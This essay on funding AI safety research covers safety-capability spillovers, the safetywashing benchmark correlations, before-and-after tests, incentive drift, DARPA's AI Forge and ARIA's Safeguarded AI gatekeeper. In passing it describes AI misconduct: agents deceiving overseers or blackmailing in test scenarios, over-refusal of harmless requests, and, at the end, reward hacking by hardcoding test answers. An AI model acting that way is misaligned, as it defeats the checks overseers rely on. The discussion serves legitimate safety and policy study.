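In an online discussion, Paul Christiano, who defended research on human feedback, agreed that much safety work also makes AI more useful, but thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers completely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. In Soares's example, a 1% speedup would take about three months off the 26 years, so the serial work would still finish with nine months to spare.

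That guess is an average over a whole field, and a single popular result could have a much larger effect. Christiano also made an exception for researchers who build more capable models to study the dangers sooner. Their work advances capability more because they aim to increase it, and most of their safety work could wait until others have built such models.

One critic replied that the balance between safety and capability is the right goal but a bad rule for making decisions. Researchers want to believe that their own work is good, and their employers are competing to build better models. The critic therefore wanted them to aim for as little spillover as they could measure. Christiano preferred to weigh the two sides directly:

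value of a project = safety progress − *X* × acceleration of AI

Here *X* is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration, and another yields 10 units of safety progress and 1 of acceleration. A rule against spillovers favours the first. By Christiano's formula, the second is better if 10 − *X* is more than 1, which means *X* is less than 9. Nobody knows the value of *X*, but Soares's example shows how it could be enormous when time is short.

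They were also partly arguing about different things. The critic used "capability" to mean general abilities such as reasoning and planning, whereas Christiano included anything that makes AI more useful to customers. A chatbot that tells fewer falsehoods is easier to sell, even if its scores in mathematics and programming stay the same. The critic considered this commercial effect small compared with that of direct work on capability. It also matters for a public agency because it attracts customers, whose interest can start a drift away from safety within the agency.

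The critic's point about bias applies strongly to an agency whose staff judge the results they funded. But a strict rule could leave the agency with projects that are easy to separate from capability but not very important. The rule makes most sense for choosing between projects that promise similar gains in safety.

Some alignment researchers would go further than Christiano and deliberately speed up the abilities that alignment research needs, such as reasoning about philosophical questions that have no answer key, so that AI systems could do more of the slow conceptual work. The objection is that the same weaknesses hold back capability researchers. Asking a model to "think step by step" seemed a harmless way to get better answers to hard questions, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Better reasoning alone also doesn't make a model trustworthy, which it must be before anyone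 can safely rely on its conclusions about alignment.

### Critch's objection to the whole distinction

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argues that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use any method that makes a model do what they want. An obedient model can help a reckless developer write the code for a dangerous one. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. Critch therefore thinks the argument often starts from a false picture, in which safety research makes humanity safer and capability research brings dangerous AI closer.

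Critch also thinks that faster progress could sometimes make people safer. If AGI came much later, there might be so many spare computer chips by then that it could suddenly become very powerful. Researchers therefore have to ask who will receive a result and what those people will do with it, since they can't tell whether a method is safe from its properties alone.

This is Critch's judgement from long experience, and "almost always" is probably too strong if it means a speed-up large enough to matter. The induction-heads research inspired new designs, but the measured gains from those designs were small. Still, the objection limits what an agency can learn from any laboratory test. A tool that checks a model's reasoning for mistakes would have different effects if the agency gave it to three outside auditors than if it gave it to every AI company in the world.

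### How the safetywashing study worked

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted verbal arguments of this kind and measured how closely scores on popular safety tests correlate with general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a capability gain as progress in safety.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test so that its scores had an average of 0 and the same spread. A technique called principal component analysis then found the set of weights that made the weighted total differ as much as possible between models:

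capability score = *w*₁ × (score on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. A model that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so most of the differences between models reflected general capability.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, and there are no ties, the correlation is:

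ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Here are five imaginary models and two imaginary safety tests:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test X | *d*² for X | Rank on test Y | *d*² for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
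| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

With five models, *n* × (*n*² − 1) is 120. Test X has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so it ranks the models almost exactly as a capability test would. Test Y has a correlation of 1 − 84/120 = 0.3, so it mostly measures something other than capability, or doesn't measure much at all.

Five models are too few for a real study. If someone shuffled the safety ranks at random, the correlation would be 0.3 or higher about a third of the time, and 0.9 or higher about one time in 24.

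### Which safety tests track capability

To put their results in context, Ren and colleagues note that scores on two American college entrance tests in mathematics have a correlation of about 0.82. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. They also turned every safety test round, where necessary, so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of their results:

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
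|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Has suitable confidence in its answers | 0.20 |
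| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. A company could improve those scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. On tests with a strongly negative correlation, more capable models were less safe.

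Similar-sounding tests often gave very different results. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for plain calibration error. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score adds a second term, which here is the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, or 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model scores better even though the two are equally well calibrated.

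Ren and colleagues are less convincing on oversight. Researchers use GPQA and QuALITY to study whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The raw score measures how many questions the model gets right, so it is bound to correlate with capability. The safety question is how much a given method of oversight improves a person's judgement of the answers, which that correlation doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues fairly complain, though, that researchers often report the raw score as if it were progress in safety.

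### Later checks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 tests, and broadly confirmed the result. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind. The correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models tended to do worse on those tests. The findings held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

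BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

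Desai and colleagues also found that tests using a language model as the judge agreed with each other more than tests of the same concept did. A high correlation with capability could therefore come partly from a shared test format.

Safety tests whose scores don't track capability may still measure different things. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses data from Ren and colleagues to compare the safety tests that had passed their check. Apart from three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), many had very little correlation with each other. An agency therefore can't simply add such scores together to measure its contribution to safety.

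Studies of AI agents have found different correlations between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined agents are to act dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Across about 20 models, this measure had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary tasks, 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the safety comparisons to about 40 models, the correlation became 0.34 for jailbreak resistance and −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, though the changes could be due to chance.

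Wang and colleagues had already seen how a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, two of their safety tests had a correlation of −0.64, so models that did better on one seemed to do worse on the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. They also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. This suggests that safety depends on developers' choices as well as on capability, although the study can't prove it.

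### What correlations can't tell a funder

All these studies compare finished models. An agency can use them to identify safety scores that are easy to raise by making a model more capable, but not to measure the effect of a particular piece of research. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA because they know more, but a method can make a model more truthful without making it much more capable. Goodfire's training with internal signals, for instance, sharply cut one model's false claims and left its scores on general tests almost unchanged.

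An agency can also fund a project as safe when it would advance capability. Resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability across existing models, but a particular defence might work by teaching the model to reason more carefully about every request, which could also improve its mathematics. The correlation would not reveal this.

### The before-and-after test

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety score, and then how much it changes scores that correlate with general capability. The models with and without the method should otherwise have the same design, data and computing power.

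Hendrycks and Mazeika's example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to notice that an input is unlike anything it saw in training. Image models that are more accurate in general also tend to be better at this, so a researcher has to subtract the improvement that higher accuracy would have brought anyway:

differential gain = change in safety − *k* × change in capability

Here *k* is the number of points by which safety usually rises for each extra point of capability. With invented numbers, suppose that *k* is 0.5 and that three methods all improve anomaly detection by 6 points:

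| Method | Change in general accuracy | Improvement expected from accuracy alone | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B | +10 | 5 | 1 |
| C | +12 | 6 | 0 |

Method C makes the model no safer than an ordinary model of the same accuracy, yet all three methods would look equal in a report that gave only the safety score. Method B is harder to judge. It has a small differential gain and a large spillover, so its value depends on Christiano's unknown *X*.

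The safety score also has to be hard to fake. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Just under 53% of the records are. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a model answers "unsafe" every time, those shares are 1 and 0.527, and its score is:

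2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models in the study, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Refusals pose a related problem, since Desai and colleagues found that models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A before-and-after test should therefore include harmless cases, so that a method can't pass by making the model useless.

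### What the before-and-after test misses

The biggest weakness of testing a model before and after a safety change is that a capability spillover may not show up in that model. Human feedback initially lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, so a before-and-after test could have shown no general capability gain. Such a test wouldn't have worked for the induction-heads research, which explained existing models without changing them. Its spillover came months later, when other people designed new models.

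Tools for researchers, such as AISI's Inspect, may similarly help the next model arrive sooner, but no test of the current model can detect that. Nor can such a test show whether someone else would have made the same discovery a month later, or whether the work used up some of what Soares calls serial time, the time left for safety research that has to be done in sequence.

Researchers also choose which capability tests to run, so someone who expects a method to improve programming could report only general-knowledge scores. An agency can reduce this risk by naming the tests before the project begins and having other people run them. Nielsen recommends regular independent reviews from varied sources, since a technology's effect on risk can change. For an alignment method, a second review after a year or two could include how companies have used it.

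Asking researchers to describe the balance between safety and capability in words is much easier but gives a funder much less information. Some papers include a questionnaire on catastrophic risk, with a question about how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The answer in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) is that the paper frames how efforts to improve capabilities should first consider safety. That may be reasonable for a theoretical paper, but the same answer would fit almost any paper about safety.

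Ren and colleagues describe how early research on robustness to corrupted images used safety scores that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards scores that didn't. Ren and colleagues expect the same shift whenever a safety score is popular and easy to raise through capability, so they prefer tests that exclude capability by design. A funder can also write the distinction between safety and capability into its rules, as the US National Science Foundation has done in a funding call.

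### Why effort moves towards what people can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this kind of drift in 1991 with their multitask model. An employee has several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. Paying for measured results makes the employee work harder on those tasks, but it can draw effort away from the rest. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the scores may rise while the teachers do less to encourage curiosity.

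A simplified version fits a programme director at a research agency. The director spends *a* hours on getting a method adopted, which the agency can count, and *s* hours on a slow question about deception, which it can't. Each hour on adoption brings a reward of *b*, in pay or reputation. Each hour on the slow question brings only the director's own satisfaction, *v*. The effort of working, *C*, depends on the total number of hours. The director chooses *a* and *s* to make this as large as possible:

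*b* × *a* + *v* × *s* − *C*(*a* + *s*)

An hour is equally tiring on either task, so the director gives every hour to the one with the higher reward. If *b* is even slightly more than *v*, the slow question gets no time. Real people don't switch so completely, but they still lean towards the task with the higher reward. Even a director who cares about safety does this, because *v* can be large and still be smaller than *b*.

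The agency can't fix this with a bonus for progress on deception, because it can't measure that progress well. It can reduce *b* instead. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a flat salary, even when it could measure one of the tasks perfectly. In a research agency, this would mean recording how many companies adopt a method but not using that number to decide whose programme gets more money.

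The before-and-after test could create the same problem if an agency used it to rank projects. Researchers would favour safety properties that already have a convenient score and neglect those that nobody can yet measure, such as whether a future model will deceive its overseers.

The model is less useful when one piece of work serves both purposes. If the only way to get a reasoning checker adopted is to make it catch more real mistakes, rewarding adoption also encourages safety work. The goals conflict when researchers must choose between making the checker faster for its customers and finding out which deceptions it misses.

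Holmström and Milgrom also found that it can help to give easily measured tasks to some employees and hard-to-measure tasks to others. An agency could have one team with adoption targets and another with no targets that works on slow questions. The targets would then give the second team no reason to abandon its questions, but it would still have to compete with the first for the agency's budget.

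## Why industrial strategy takes an interest in safety results

Governments will be keen to help an agency that gives one of its teams a target for AI adoption. Britain and the United States both have plans to support their AI industries and get people to use those industries' products. These plans will be hard to carry out if hospitals, grid operators and armed forces don't trust AI enough to buy it, so officials hope safety research will build that trust.

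### How a safety check creates customers

A hospital loses far more from a missed cancer than an online shop loses from a wrong answer about refunds. Suppose an AI system for reading scans saves a hospital £20 a scan, and each extra cancer it misses costs £50,000 in compensation and later treatment. The system is worth buying if:

£20 > (chance of an extra missed cancer) × £50,000

The hospital breaks even at one extra miss in 2,500 scans, so engineers can win its business by making the system's extra misses rarer than that.

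AI assurance can open a market for a system that is already accurate enough but doesn't sell because buyers can't tell. Suppose a hospital would gain £20 a scan from a system before counting the cost of its errors. The hospital thinks two error rates are equally likely: one extra miss in 5,000 scans, which would cost £10 a scan, or one in 1,000, which would cost £50. The average cost is £30, so the hospital declines. If an auditor showed that the system had the lower rate, the hospital would buy the same system and gain £10 a scan.

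Even a poor audit may be enough. Suppose the auditor passes every good system and also passes a share *f* of the bad ones. Among systems that pass, misses then cost on average:

(10 + 50*f*) / (1 + *f*) pounds per scan

This stays below £20 as long as *f* is below one third. With *f* at 0.3, the hospital would be right to buy any system that passed, even though 23% of those systems would be bad. An auditor who only wanted to get AI into hospitals could stop improving the audit there, but a safety researcher would want to carry on, especially if mistakes could also hurt people who had no say in the purchase.

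Some evidence suggests that customers think this way. In June 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors were asking for assurance evidence before investing, and that insurers were considering it when deciding on cover. The think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that poor interpretability was holding back AI in the American public sector. Neither measured how many sales distrust had prevented, and techUK represents an industry that would gain from more trust.

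### Interpretability as a national asset

In America, AI safety researchers helped make the economic case themselves. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the White House in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that "dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability". They compared AI to biotechnology, where understanding how things worked had been the key to mastering them.

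In June 2025, a fellow on an AI safety policy programme turned the idea into a plan in the Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The memo quotes a 2021 warning from a bipartisan national commission that leaders won't adopt AI systems that are unpredictable in harmful ways. It adds that AI companies thought they might need five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some forecasters expected AI to match people's general abilities by 2027. The government would then have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understood and slowing down, which the memo equates with falling behind.

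The memo proposes grants and prizes, as well as tax credits for companies that do interpretability research and for businesses that adopt interpretable AI. The government could also promise to buy interpretability tools that don't exist yet. Agencies would work with companies to find and fix weaknesses that matter to national security. When buying AI, they would count a poor understanding of the system as a cost. For example, an agency might add $2 million to a $10 million bid because the system is poorly understood, and so choose a better-understood rival at $11 million.

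These incentives need a way to rank companies' interpretability work, and the memo concedes that nobody has one yet. Some of the benefits the memo describes would also improve the product. For example, interpretability might let engineers correct a model's outdated facts without making it worse at other things.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness is under the heading "Accelerate AI Innovation", alongside the removal of red tape. Control here means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and robustness means that a system keeps working properly under attack. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration's reason for funding this research was that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

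The section recommends a development programme led by the defence research agency DARPA, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It also recommends prioritising these subjects in the national AI research plan and holding an event where academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. The defence, energy and homeland security departments would help run the event. The section has no equivalent of the memo's tax credits or its preference for interpretable AI in government purchases.

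The plan's evaluation section is more openly commercial. It calls for the Department of Energy and NSF to fund places where researchers can test AI systems in realistic settings and then "translate them to the market". Elsewhere the administration blames slow adoption in healthcare on distrust, but also on complicated regulation and a lack of standards, which better safety research alone wouldn't fix.

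### What DARPA has funded

The recommended programme now exists as AI Forge. In January 2026 eight leading AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 American defence and intelligence agencies, along with other officials, and agreed on the main research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 of them, five each for interpretability, control and robustness.

Alignment researchers would also choose many of these problems. DARPA wants tests of AI agents for deception and for goals that shift over time, and estimates of the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. It wants models that stop and ask a person when they are unsure and the stakes are high. It also wants secure enclosures built on the assumption that the agent inside may be untrustworthy. DARPA argues that companies neglect such problems because solving them brings no immediate profit, which is a good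 reason to spend public money on them.

Other items on the list are closer to capability. One of the five interpretability problems is about evaluating AI systems that do scientific research, but its stated aims include making those systems better at planning and carrying out research, and AI is one of the fields DARPA names. One of the robustness problems concerns models that keep learning after release. DARPA starts from the view that the benefits of such learning outweigh its risks, and asks researchers to secure it against attackers.

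The officials in charge don't treat this mixture as a problem. When NSF announced the programme, it said it hoped the research would help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. In the same announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, a senior NSF official, said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities".

AI Forge was still at an early stage in August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. Each project lasts a year, and first-round projects could cost at most $1.5 million. Even funding one project at that price for every problem would cost $22.5 million, less than AISI's Alignment Project. A separate DARPA programme, CLARA, combines AI predictions with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions and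 supply chains as possible uses.

### Britain's market for assurance

In September 2025 the UK government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in which the AI minister, Feryal Clark, linked assurance to the government's Industrial Strategy and its plan to increase AI use across the country. Officials valued the assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured by what it adds to the economy. They counted more than 524 companies and an estimated 12,500 jobs. They thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035, close to the figure that Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave for 2030.

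To get there, the market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years. The estimate also depends on the country first overcoming the barriers to using AI widely, a condition Clark repeated to MPs in DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). Yet officials want assurance because they expect it to lower those barriers. The estimate therefore partly assumes the success that assurance is supposed to bring, which makes it weak evidence of how much a given safety result would be worth.

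The government committed much less money than these figures might suggest. Its AI Assurance Innovation Fund, meant to pay for new ways of finding and dealing with risks from highly capable AI, has £11 million, less than half the size of the Alignment Project. Officials planned to open the fund in spring 2026 and said they would look at using it to test assurance methods alongside new AI products, to encourage adoption. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still gave the fund's size as £11 million that July.

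The other main commitment was a consortium to turn assurance into a profession, starting with a code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need. By June 2026 the computing institute BCS was leading this work and techUK was leading an industry advisory group. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement, were central to the work on new methods.

Some of this could make AI safer. The roadmap says customers can't easily judge the quality of the assurance on sale, and cites a report that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm. Customers who buy bad assurance may trust a system more than they should, so better methods and better-trained assessors would protect people as well as help the industry. But a market can reach £18.8 billion even if its checks are poor, just as the hospital could profit from an audit that passed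 30% of bad systems.

### Alignment as clean energy

Some alignment researchers welcome the economic interest and compare alignment to clean energy. For decades people dismissed solar power as a luxury. Then public research and large-scale production cut the cost of solar panels from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents, and customers with no interest in the climate began to buy them. The conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, switched to renewable power in 2015 because it offered lower and steadier prices.

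These researchers hope that alignment can follow the same path. Companies already train their models with human feedback because customers like the results, whether or not the companies care about alignment. If governments funded neglected ideas, some might prove both safer and more profitable, and companies would adopt those without a law forcing them to. People who make this argument are also trying to persuade politicians who think safety work would let other countries get ahead. They accept that such methods are very unlikely to be enough for AI far beyond human ability, and that more capable models bring new alignment problems.

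The comparison with solar power fits some alignment methods better than others. A cheaper solar panel still makes electricity without burning coal, but a cheaper alignment method may lose the part that made it safe, as step-by-step supervision did when automatic labels replaced people's judgements. Solar farms can also replace coal plants, whereas selling an aligned chatbot doesn't shut down anything dangerous, and the profits may pay for a stronger model that is harder to align.

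One reader objected that companies could collect alignment subsidies by presenting capability work as safety work, and asked whether the government could tell the difference. This is a serious problem. Suppose the government offers a tax credit that refunds 20% of spending on interpretability. A company that spent $10 million on Goodfire's idea of using a model's internal signals to shorten its reasoning could truthfully call the work interpretability and collect $2 million for a cost saving it would have pursued anyway.

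AI Forge is less exposed to this kind of relabelling. A tax credit goes to every company that meets a definition, whereas AI Forge's council picks individual university projects and expects researchers to release the results under open licences. But a funder can itself mix safety and capability goals when it writes a call for proposals, as DARPA did by including better AI scientists among its aims for interpretability.

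Another reader thought the clean-energy argument depended on nobody building a dangerously misaligned superintelligence before market incentives took effect. Supporters replied that they hoped there was enough time but didn't know. That uncertainty weakens the case for relying on the market alone, although it doesn't count against funding alignment methods that happen to sell well.

People have also disagreed about military funding. AE Studio, a company whose staff have promoted the clean-energy argument, runs a government-funded programme that, according to Vaiana, pairs alignment researchers with engineers for two weeks. When DARPA paid for such a programme, one critic compared it to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. A defender answered that the armed forces would build AI anyway, and that the systems would just be less reliable if alignment researchers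 stayed away. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* similarly called it crucial that alignment research reach military uses.

A third person asked whether the funders mainly wanted more reliable versions of today's models or ways to align much more capable systems. This question matters more for drift, because a funder's answer largely determines which proposals win. AE Studio replied that it wanted many kinds of ideas, especially ones that nobody else would test. The think tank IAPS welcomed the Action Plan's research programme but similarly hoped it would cover subjects that industry neglects.

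Industrial strategy gives governments a much weaker reason to fund research that might show a system is too dangerous to use at all. That could be the most valuable finding for safety, but a government trying to increase adoption would lose a market, and it may fear that rivals will gain the business if it alone acts on the finding.

### How the interest reaches an insulated agency

Ministers can act on this interest by pressing agencies to help, which is easiest with bodies inside government. DARPA held its workshop with AI companies about six months after the Action Plan recommended a programme, and AISI has a leading part in the work that followed the British roadmap. A minister could ask ARIA to join that work but couldn't order it to, because ARIA is insulated by statute.

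Partners can influence an agency without any such order, because they offer things it wants, such as money. Suppose a programme director has £10 million to spend and every project costs £5 million. Companies will pay half the cost of an assurance tool but nothing towards a slow project on deception, so the director can fund either four tools or two slow projects. Even if the director values a slow project at one and a half times as much as a tool, the four tools are worth more in total.

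If partners pay a share *m* of the cost of a tool, a slow project has to be worth more than this many times as much to win:

1 / (1 − *m*)

Each public pound supports £2 of work when partners pay half the cost, and £4 when they pay three quarters. If the tools make AI safer, the director has made a reasonable choice, because public money has gone further. But the partners have changed what the agency funds, and the Act doesn't prevent this, since ARIA decides whom to work with. Companies that help to pay for AISI's Alignment Project could have a similar effect, depending on how much say they get.

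Partners also control models and computing power that money can't easily replace. Academics can't study the inside of a company's private model without its permission, and few universities could afford the computing power to train a comparable one. AI Forge is meant to solve this by bringing companies' models and computers together with university researchers. In return, according to DARPA's page *AI Forge*, companies gain credibility with national security customers and can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. Their advice is useful because they know better than anyone where their models fail. But they would also be helping to design the tests that the government later uses to decide whether to buy their products.

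Future users can draw an agency in with requests that are hard to refuse. A hospital that asks for a way to check the AI that reads its scans has a real problem, and working on it may teach researchers about failures they would never see in a laboratory. An agency that agrees may be adapting sensibly to what it has learned. But if it agrees every time, it ends up working on the dangers that existing customers have noticed and neglects those that no customer has faced yet, such as a system so capable that people can't tell whether it is deceiving them.

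An agency that wants to have an impact will find all these offers more attractive, because new companies, jobs and sales are easy to count. They are also easy for ARIA to justify, given its duty to consider economic growth. A programme director on a short term will notice a growing market even if no minister mentions it.

These influences are easier to see at AI Forge than they would be at ARIA. DARPA plans to revise its published list of problems every six months, so outsiders could compare versions and notice if, for instance, tests for deception disappeared while AI for scientific research gained a second entry. A programme director at ARIA could make the same change one grant at a time, which would be harder to notice.

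## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

ARIA made large, public changes to Safeguarded AI. In 2024 it published the programme's plan, which it calls a thesis. It cancelled an £18 million award in November 2025 and replaced the thesis in May 2026. Anyone can therefore compare the programme's original aims with its current work.

### The original design

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that testing alone could never show that a powerful AI system is safe. Evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and passing those tests gives little confidence about how the model will respond to others. Dalrymple hoped instead for the kind of assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation (ARIA's launch statement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

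The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system act only when there is a checkable proof that it will stay within agreed limits. For an AI controller that balances supply and demand on a power grid, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and of whatever affects it, such as the weather.
2. They write a safety specification, which states exactly what must not happen in that model and how small the risk has to be.
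3. AI systems train the controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A simple program checks the proof. The controller gets to run the grid only if the proof is valid.

The 2024 thesis from ARIA includes a sample specification, which in words comes to this:

*P*(the AI harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Suppose the model covers one week on the grid. Out of 10,000 possible weeks, the controller prevents harmful power cuts in 250 and causes them in 2. It does far more good than harm, but it fails because 2 in 10,000 is over the limit. The limit also has to hold for every plausible starting condition, including a freezing, windless evening in January.

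In one variant, the proof covers one action at a time. Before the controller acts, a checker has to confirm that a backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the checker can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. This would let people use a very capable controller without understanding how it makes its decisions.

All of this guarantees safety only in the model. If the engineers built the model without allowing for a storm that brings down two power lines at once, a dangerous controller could still have a valid safety proof. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the model and the specification.

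ARIA committed £59 million over four years and divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It put £3.5 million into its first call, for the mathematical theory behind the tools. A further £14.2 million was for the software platform and its interfaces (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*). Nine teams began studying possible applications (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply.

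ARIA intended the £18 million for machine learning to go to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt frontier models, the most capable available, to write the mathematical models, find the proofs and train the controllers. ARIA planned to publish the tools openly but wanted the machine-learning work done in secret, under strict governance conditions, because success "would substantially facilitate AI misuse". A method for making AI reliably follow a safety specification could also make it follow a specification written by a criminal.

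### Economic value in the 2024 plan

Safeguarded AI had a commercial side from the beginning. ARIA wanted a demonstration in a field where fully deploying the technology would be worth billions of pounds. It pointed out that balancing Britain's power grid had cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would save a lot of money.

Dalrymple's safety argument also depended on gatekept AI making money. The most ambitious hope was that scientists worldwide would come to accept that gatekeepers could work, and that countries and companies would then agree to use the most powerful AI only behind them. But anyone who did so would give up the profits of unrestricted AI, at least for a time. In a simple game-theory model, Dalrymple found that such an agreement could hold if it made superhuman AI safe to use freely within 15 years and if, in the meantime, gatekept AI earned more than 5%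 of what unrestricted AI would.

A demonstration that saved nobody any money would therefore have been a poor argument for safety, so the talk of economic value in 2024 isn't a sign of drift. But it did make drift possible later, because if hope of an agreement faded, the programme could keep pursuing the same commercial targets without their safety purpose.

### The cancelled award

ARIA opened the final competition for the £18 million in June 2025, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It had already offered to pay up to five teams to prepare proposals over three and a half months. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

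Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend. Many of the abilities that the non-profit was supposed to develop now seemed likely "to come online soon by default", so paying a dedicated team to develop them looked much less worthwhile.

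Dalrymple mentioned to Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would probably end without a winner. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, and quickly agreed. They then called Ilan Gur, the chief executive at the time, who said, "Great, let's do it."

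According to Dalrymple, four people redirected 30% of the programme's budget in one conversation and one call. Parliament meant ARIA to have this freedom, and it kept public money from going to work that might soon be obsolete. But he doesn't mention anyone from outside the agency, or anyone whose job was to ask how the change would affect the programme's safety purpose. The interview is ARIA's own account, published on its website, so it may leave out other discussions.

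Part of the forecast came true within a year. In October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). Until recently, proofs about software took experts years. But a software library is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid. The result doesn't show that frontier models can write a trustworthy model of a grid, or train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify formally.

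"By default" also needs some qualification, because ARIA may have contributed slightly to the trend it expected to happen without its help. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and one of the authors, Jason Gross, leads a small project that ARIA funds. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists that project and another, a large benchmark for software verification.

### Proof checking as a training signal

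ARIA moved the £18 million into its tools, which are meant to make formal verification faster and cheaper. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or other system meets its specification. The same tools could help companies train models.

Companies often train models to program by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5) and (9, 1). A model could write a program that recognises those two pairs and returns 5 and 9. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes the tests this way without solving the problem.

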